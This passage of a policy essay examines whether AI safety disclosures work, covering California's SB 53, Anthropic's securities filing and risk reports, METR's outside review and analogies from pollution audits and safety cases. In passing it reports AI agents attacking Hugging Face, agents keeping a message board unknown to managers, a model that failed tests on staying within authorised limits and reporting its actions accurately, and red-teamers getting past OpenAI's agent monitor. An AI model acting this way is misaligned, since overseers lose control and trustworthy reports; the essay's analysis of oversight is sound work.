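Illinois requires large developers to name points of contact in a statement to the state, as Levi and colleagues explain, but a contact doesn't vouch for the safety report. Developers can also face penalties for failing to obtain the required audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These audits should make some false statements easier to discover.

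California's ban covers every frontier developer, but the law's penalty section mentions only large ones, so a smaller developer could break the ban without facing a fine under the act. The whistleblower rules do more to support the ban. An employee who works on critical safety risks may report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must share reports from this channel with officers and directors at least once a quarter, unless the report accuses them. An executive who had received such a report would have trouble claiming good faith for a statement that contradicted it.

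When the act passed, people were already debating whether the ban would make developers more guarded. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the penalty does more good than harm if developers have to say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 probably requires. Another replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, which drew the response that a further reason can still make things worse. Which side is right depends on how much detail California requires. The ban gives a developer's lawyers one more reason to write "We manage risk appropriately" if that sentence satisfies the act, but if the act requires the number of tests failed, the ban makes that number more trustworthy.

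### Anthropic's securities filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026) is a registration statement, which carries heavier liability than most company documents. Sarbanes-Oxley certifications begin only with a company's later quarterly and annual reports. But once a registration statement takes effect, buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood without proving that anyone knew about it. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care. The 1995 protection for forecasts excludes initial public offerings, though courts may still count specific warnings in a company's favor.

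The sums involved can be far larger than under SB 53. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and a false statement later caused a 5% fall in their price, buyers could claim up to

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

That is 500 times the maximum fine for one violation in California. If liability makes companies more candid, Anthropic should have been more candid in this filing than in its safety documents.

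Anthropic's filing and its safety documents both discuss whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. One threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing with the safety documents, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the new text in the second version.

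| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on AI-accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of two; threshold not met |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on research was "in line with current trends" |
| 26 October | Original securities filing | Anthropic "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards |
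| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries do not necessarily contradict each other. As Zinner points out, the card covers a single model, while the filing covers the direction of the company's research. The September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also assessed one model. Anthropic told investors the news first, in a risk factor, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the system cards could therefore have missed it.

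Securities law would encourage the change of 2 November. "May not identify" presents a failure as hypothetical, which is risky if the failure has already happened, as Alphabet learned. Anthropic replaced a standard warning with an admission within a week. Its reasons aren't public, and new data may have influenced the change more than lawyers did. The outside evaluator METR had been examining the same question with access to internal records. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July.

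The safety documents had disclosed the issue. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic was "less confident" than before that it remained below the threshold, because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated definition of the threshold, so readers comparing it with earlier reports have to account for changes in both the definition and the models.

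The filing provides less evidence than the risk report. Zinner notes that it does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. Confidentiality accounts for part of the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish. An investor could prove the filing's central sentence false only by showing that Anthropic had made no such determination or did not expect what it said it expected.

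That sentence also shows a weakness in counting details. In the wording Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall. Software like that used by Hope, Hu and Lu would score the passage at zero because it contains no date, percentage or name, even though it states one of the most important facts in the filing.

Candour may also have carried little commercial risk in this case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as building the company's business plan around AI that improves AI, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. Many investors would then regard faster progress as good news. The filing was more guarded about existential risk, which is less marketable. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned the subject only briefly, treated misaligned models mostly as an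 ordinary business problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". Securities law does little to correct this, because it requires companies to disclose what could hurt shareholders, and a company can do that fully while writing little about harm to everyone else.

### Should an executive sign the safety report?

California's SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier version treated false statements as perjury, but legislators removed the criminal penalty after technology companies and investors objected that founders could go to jail over an honest misjudgement. That fear was exaggerated, because perjury requires knowingly lying, but a nervous executive might still have wanted to certify as little as possible.

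New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive AI incident reports, has a working model for executive certification. Since 2024 it has required the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security at each bank or insurer it supervises to sign an annual statement on cybersecurity. They must either certify that the company materially complied with the rules or admit that it did not, list the failures and give a timetable for fixing them. The second option lets executives at companies with problems sign a truthful statement. The department has fined companies for false certificates, including under an earlier version of the rule. In 2022 Carnival, a cruise company with a licence to sell insurance, paid $5 million in a case that included improper certifications.

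If the wrong person signs, they could become a scapegoat. A head of safety may know the most about the tests but have no power to delay a release, so a chief executive could overrule their objection and still get their signature. The HealthSouth scandal ended very differently for the finance chiefs than for their boss. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC sued the company and its head of security but not the chief executive. If safety staff expected the same treatment, the most careful of them might refuse the job. The chief executive should sign for the company. The people who ran the tests should provide sub-certifications that, as in New York, allow them to record a failure.

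Defensive drafting is harder to prevent. An executive who must certify a 300-page system card will ask lawyers to remove every sentence that could turn out to be wrong. The lawyers will probably first cut the researchers' doubts and odd observations, which are often the most useful part. It would be better for the executive to leave the card unsigned and certify a short list of facts set by the regulator: which tests the company completed on the final model, which commitments it missed, and how many times, to its knowledge, a model left its test environment. The executive would not have to certify that a catastrophe is unlikely, since nobody can know that the way an accountant knows a bank balance.

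A fixed list of questions would also prevent developers from avoiding a topic by leaving it out, but they might stop publishing anything beyond the list. If legislators think that loss is too great, they could penalise inadequate precautions instead of false statements, as Britain's Bribery Act does, or rely on general consumer law, as California has in its suit against OpenAI. Companies would then gain less from vague wording, but courts would have to decide which precautions are adequate for a new technology.

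Even a well-designed certificate covers only what the signer knows. The OpenAI managers who had not heard about the agents' message board could honestly have certified that they knew of no such board. A sub-certification from the team that had seen the board might have brought it to the managers' attention.

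## Anthropic's risk reports and outside verification

An outsider with access to a company's records can catch mistakes in a report that an executive would sign in good faith. The nonprofit METR found one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do, and its summary of the answers counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR (2026) had larger objections to Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. It thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support this. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Readers of the original would have seen a sound conclusion but could not have discovered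 the miscount.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and very little of what the press picked out was boilerplate. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using an unreleased model more capable than any it sold, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that for eleven months it had not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious item in the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the candour, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

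The public and private versions differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the version that METR read. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

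METR concluded in its November review that the public report had understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The company's threshold was a doubling, and an executive could honestly have certified "less than two" whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.1. METR did agree with Anthropic that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the dispute was about how close the company was to its own early warning, not about whether it had hidden an immediate danger.

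### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the report alongside a larger study of the acceleration, which Anthropic had invited it to conduct, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

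Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR measured acceleration by dividing the score's rate of increase after October 2025 by its rate before then. Its main analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers brought the figure down to 1.4.

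Benchmarks alone therefore don't establish that the pace has doubled. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of other evidence it saw inside the company.

It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace had exactly doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing at

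2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result, and the experiment may fail.

### What Anthropic withheld

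Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss.

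According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

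The concern that publishing a training method would speed up every developer is a better reason for redaction than ordinary trade secrecy, because publication could then harm the public as well as Anthropic. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the text the safety argument alone would justify removing. METR reported the safety argument without endorsing it.

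Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the text noted it, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. Evidence about rogue agents is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about what speeds up research. A regulator could receive the withheld material in confidence, which would address most of Anthropic's concern about rivals, though any extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

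Without that material, the public can still check a few things. The research group Epoch AI compared four public measures of AI capability and found that progress on three of them had sped up since 2023. It linked the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so its analysis doesn't establish what happened at Anthropic after October 2025.

Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* that it produced eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Every standard economic model Kwa tried suggested that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and a researcher's output is in any case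 different from how fast the models improve.

| Claim | What the public can check | What rests on METR's word |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general has improved faster | Public benchmark scores | Nothing |
| Anthropic's pace has about doubled | Scores of its released models | Scores and dates of unreleased models; the redacted measures |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | The published code figure, which is weak evidence | Interviews and internal data |
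| The August report understated the acceleration | Its public wording | The private wording and the data behind the 1.97 |

METR has given readers some grounds to trust it. It takes no fee from the companies it reviews. Its *Funding update* of August 2026 records about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could buy its own computing if it had to. It has also published conclusions that were presumably unwelcome to Anthropic. However, it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which METR disclosed, and it had a colleague check that person's work.

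### The audit trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what keeps outside checkers honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

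Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. The auditors had filed their reports on time and in the proper form, with many of the readings just under the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditor's character.

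The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could shut them down.

Repeat measurements can deter lying even when they are fairly rare. If engineers recheck one reading in ten at random, an auditor who falsifies 20 readings will escape detection with probability

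0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. METR's work at Anthropic had few of them:

| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Anthropic invited METR |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Donors; free use of Anthropic's models |
| Repeat checks | Engineers remeasured a random sample | None by another outsider with the same access |
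| After a bad result | The regulator could act against the plant | No automatic legal consequence |

METR's lack of a fee removes the most obvious temptation that Gujarat's auditors faced. But the need for access can create a similar one, because a reviewer who never gets inside an AI company has little to publish. Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. The members of METR's own team were all honest and still did not fully agree on how much Anthropic had accelerated.

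### Who could require a check

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 look more like Gujarat's old system, because each developer will hire its own auditor. They will also check only compliance. An auditor who checks only whether Anthropic assessed the acceleration and published the result, as it promised in its framework, could approve "not yet by a factor of 2" without calculating the 1.97.

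The European AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The provider cannot choose the evaluator or edit what the evaluator tells the Office. But officials must protect trade secrets, so the public might learn less from an investigation than it did from METR.

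The European code of practice also commits signatories to outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. It makes exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and that it prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 sets up little outside checking, so such checking depends heavily on what the state builds now.

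The state will struggle to find people who have the expertise and no ties to the industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California agency that receives incident reports. These moves don't discredit their advice, but they suggest that Gujarat's random draw would have a very small pool, and that central payment and repeat checks would be easier to copy first.

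### Employees as a check

Staff already have the access that outsiders must negotiate for. SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel and forbids developers to punish covered employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

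The final act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. At Anthropic, the person who wrote the risk assessment would probably qualify. An engineer who maintained the benchmark index and noticed that the public wording didn't match it might not qualify, and a contractor who saw that the biological weapons filters were off would not.

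An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so the engineer would have some protection if they reported a false statement that SB 53 prohibits. The gap in protection is widest for dangers that break no law. Many of the most useful warnings would concern such dangers, because SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. An employee who thinks a lawful threshold is reckless would need the new protection.

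"Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the scheme as a whole, though it may be fair for people outside the safety teams. Even a protected employee must decide that a discrepancy is worth risking a career, and the difference between 1.97 and "less than two" is unlikely to persuade one. Outside reviewers routinely examine such details.

### Can verification become theater too?

Gujarat's old audits show that outside reviews can be empty. New York's bias audits are a milder example, since one auditor apparently passed every tool it reported on. METR's reviews of Anthropic were better because they disclosed information that the company had not. But the arrangements behind them could easily allow an empty review.

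A company can keep the scope of an outside review narrow. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, without the wider access that METR's other team had. During the larger study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The reviewers disclosed these limits, but a less scrupulous reviewer could have left them out, which would have made the reviews look more thorough.

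Another weakness is that Anthropic sets the terms of access. It could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), in October the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, under terms that do not let it block their conclusions. It can still require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. These are improvements, but Anthropic granted them voluntarily and could make the next agreement less generous. Developers that never invited outside reviewers have faced no comparable scrutiny of their claims about acceleration.

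A check can also come too late. The August report covered the period to 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice its old rate, it had by then made as much progress as it once made in

113 × 2 = 226 days

or about seven and a half months. The review was still useful, and within a week Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Whether METR's work prompted that admission isn't public.

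Checklist verification is easy to fake because an auditor can tick "survey conducted" without reading the answers. METR read the answers in the February survey and found the miscount. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

Attacking a safeguard is harder to turn into a formality than reading a description of it. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the patches, so the public currently has only the company's word.

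## Whether writing the document changes decisions

A safety document can do some good even if outsiders learn nothing from it, because somebody inside the company has to write it. An author who must report a test result has to find out whether anyone ran the test. A named approver has more reason to be careful than an anonymous committee. An engineer who can't get two more weeks of testing by arguing for caution in general may get them by pointing out that the company can't release the model while a required section is blank.

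The claim is that a company required to write the document will sometimes decide differently from an otherwise identical company that isn't. This could be true even if lawyers later reduced the public version to boilerplate.

| If writing changes decisions | If it does not |
|---|---|
| Companies redesign products, delay releases or add tests while they write | The plan is the same before and after |
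| Authors find problems that managers did not know about | Authors start from the conclusion and look for support |
| Companies under the duty start to do better than similar ones without it | The two groups change at the same rate |

A delay alone is weak evidence, since writing takes time and can hold up a release without improving it.

### Rules that require a plan

A regulator can tell a factory which equipment to install or how much pollution it may emit. It can also require the factory to study its own hazards and write a plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examined such planning rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and thought they worked best where companies differ greatly and regulators can't easily measure the result. Catastrophic AI risk seems to fit both conditions, but a regulator that can't measure the result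 will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that officials have to intervene at several stages, partly because the meaning of "good management" is so unclear.

Massachusetts has an unusual rule that requires companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. Factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must regularly work out how they could use less, and a certified planner must approve the plan. The full plan stays at the factory, and the state receives only a summary.

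*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases at plants under planning rules, which 14 states had, with changes at other plants. The rules were associated with a fall of about 30% in the weight of chemicals released, and plants under them were more likely to take steps to create less waste in the first place. The effect lasted about six years, perhaps because plants had made the cheap improvements and had only expensive ones left, or perhaps because staff began to copy the previous plan.

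The 30% figure comes from plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these programmes, cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The states that adopted planning rules may also have been stricter in other ways. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, found relatively few empirical studies, so there was little other research to compare the result with.

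Even so, this is the best evidence that a plan can matter when the public never reads it. It may not carry over to AI, because all the plants also had to publish their total releases every year, and their managers knew that neighbours and officials would see those totals whatever was in the plan. An AI developer has no comparable annual figure for catastrophic risk.

### Environmental impact statements

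The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they approve a major project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a dam or a highway. It does not forbid harmful projects. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions.

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied how the National Environmental Policy Act affected the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. To write environmental impact statements, the agencies had to employ people who understood rivers and wildlife. Engineers had to listen to these specialists because outside groups could challenge a weak statement in court and a judge could stop the project. The statements thus gave cautious staff more influence, but largely because of the threat of a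 lawsuit. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in such cases, which on Taylor's account should weaken the specialists' position.

Projects change while agencies write environmental impact statements. In a 2016 study, John Ruple and Mark Capone compared what oil and gas companies first proposed on federal land in the American West with what agencies finally approved. The approved versions generally had smaller expected environmental effects. However, a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants, and the estimates of harm came from the statements themselves. There is also no good comparison group, because the National Environmental Policy Act covers nearly every large federal project.

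The text of environmental impact statements has often been poor. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, checked the forecasts in the statements for 29 projects and found that few were clearly wrong but many were too vague to test. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported in 1997 that agencies sometimes started the analysis after they had in effect made the decision, and that some wrote mainly to survive lawsuits. Final statements published between 2013 and 2018 averaged 661 pages. In 2023 Congress set a normal limit of 150 pages, excluding appendices. Lawsuits made engineers listen to biologists, but they probably also encouraged agencies to write several hundred pages that few people read.

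### Privacy officers

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. The officers with the most influence were in the United States and Germany, where many took part in decisions about new products. American officers said executives listened because the Federal Trade Commission might punish conduct that no rule had specifically banned, and because state laws required companies to tell customers about data breaches. In France and Spain, privacy staff focused more on meeting formal legal requirements and had less say in business decisions.

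This suggests that a long list of required paperwork can keep cautious staff busy without giving them influence. But Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and people rarely describe their own work as ineffective. Officers can also be included in meetings without affecting what engineers build. Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other technology workers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found little sign that the officers' ideas had reached the people who designed the products.

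### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that some AI developers now promise to write. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The analysts had rated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although the fleet often leaked fuel. BAE Systems presented its work as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent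 adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe look for material to support that belief and tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The completed document then did further harm by reassuring people that somebody had dealt with the risks. An AI developer creates much the same pressure when it announces a launch date before its staff finish the system card.

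The review is strong evidence of how a safety case can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Haddon-Cave was investigating a disaster and nobody counts the fires that good safety cases prevent. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. The review recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger.

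### Safety clutter

Much smaller documents can have the same fault. In a 2018 paper titled "Safety clutter", Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues introduced the term for procedures, forms and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. A company may ask for the same information on two forms, apply a rule for crane operators to office staff, or specify a simple task in needless detail.

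Clutter builds up because managers find it easier to add a form than to remove one. After an accident, a new checklist shows that the company responded. A manager who removes a checklist gains little if all goes well and may get the blame if anything goes wrong. Workers then spend time on forms they consider useless, and may take the useful ones less seriously.

Rae and Provan distinguish "safety work", the activities people do in the name of safety, from the safety of the work itself. Their research explains how safety work can fail to make the work safer, but it doesn't measure what share of safety paperwork is useless or how many accidents such paperwork causes. A form that looks pointless to the person filling it in may still help someone else spot a pattern. A company could test whether a form helps by dropping it at half its sites and comparing the results, though most lawyers would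 be reluctant to approve this.

### Stanford's research review

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers who want money from certain programmes to describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields responds, often with questions or suggestions, and the researchers receive no money until they have completed the process.

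In *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year of the review they ran with an AI grant programme. Among researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Only about 26 people answered, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the involvement of people the research would affect, misuse of the results, and who was represented in the data.

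These answers show that many participants thought the review mattered, but not how large the changes were or whether they made anyone safer. Some researchers may also have been polite to a panel they would meet again. The panel, which read and replied to every statement and could delay funding, may have had more effect than the writing. SB 53 gives no official a comparable role, so the Stanford result is better evidence for reviewing drafts than for publishing finished documents.

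### OpenAI's pause over Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, because Astra, then an unreleased model, had performed so strongly in internal evaluations. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

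The pause came only weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was reason enough to tighten security. OpenAI's later posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), make it possible to separate the causes to some extent:

| What OpenAI did | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped some reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
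| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The possible Critical rating |
| Monitored Astra whenever it used tools, not only in training and tests | The possible Critical rating |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Unclear; probably both |

The extra monitoring is the clearest case, because OpenAI says it added this requirement after it determined on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. The company estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The security changes as a whole brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

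A written threshold therefore seems to have led OpenAI to pause work it would otherwise have continued. However, outsiders have only the company's account of how much work stopped, and because OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny at the time, it might have paused even without a framework. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

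The episode is better evidence about the effect of commitments than about the effect of reports. OpenAI had published the first version of its framework in December 2023, long before anyone had a launch date for Astra to defend, and the staff who ran the tests in August could cite a limit the company had already set. A system card written just before release gives staff much less to cite.

### A cancelled launch and a resignation

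OpenAI went further in September, when it dropped the planned October launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News (2026) explains in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of its standards. The test results clearly changed a release decision, but it is unknown whether OpenAI would have run the same tests without having to report on them.

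Days later, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He called for the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing the problems that appeared, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

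OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

If reports give cautious staff influence, Robinson was well placed to use it, but he left because he thought OpenAI was still not careful enough. This is serious evidence against the idea that reports alone can slow a company down. But in the published extracts from his essay, Robinson criticises OpenAI's pace and culture without claiming that the reports were empty or that writing them never changed a launch. OpenAI might also have been even less careful without the reports, and one former employee's judgement can't rule that out. In its reply, OpenAI lists improvements but doesn't address whether launches leave enough time for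 care.

The cancelled launch and the resignation are compatible, because a company can stop a model that fails its tests and still move too fast to find the failures nobody has thought to test for. To measure the effect of writing the document, a researcher would need dated drafts, the launch plan before each draft, and a record of what changed afterwards. A regulator or an auditor could ask for these, but no developer appears to have published them.

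### When a written assessment becomes a liability

Disclosure can also discourage the internal work it is supposed to reveal. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that without a required minimum level of assessment, a company can report less by assessing less.

Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a fault, and that finding the fault early would save the company $5 million. The test is worth running, because its expected net benefit is

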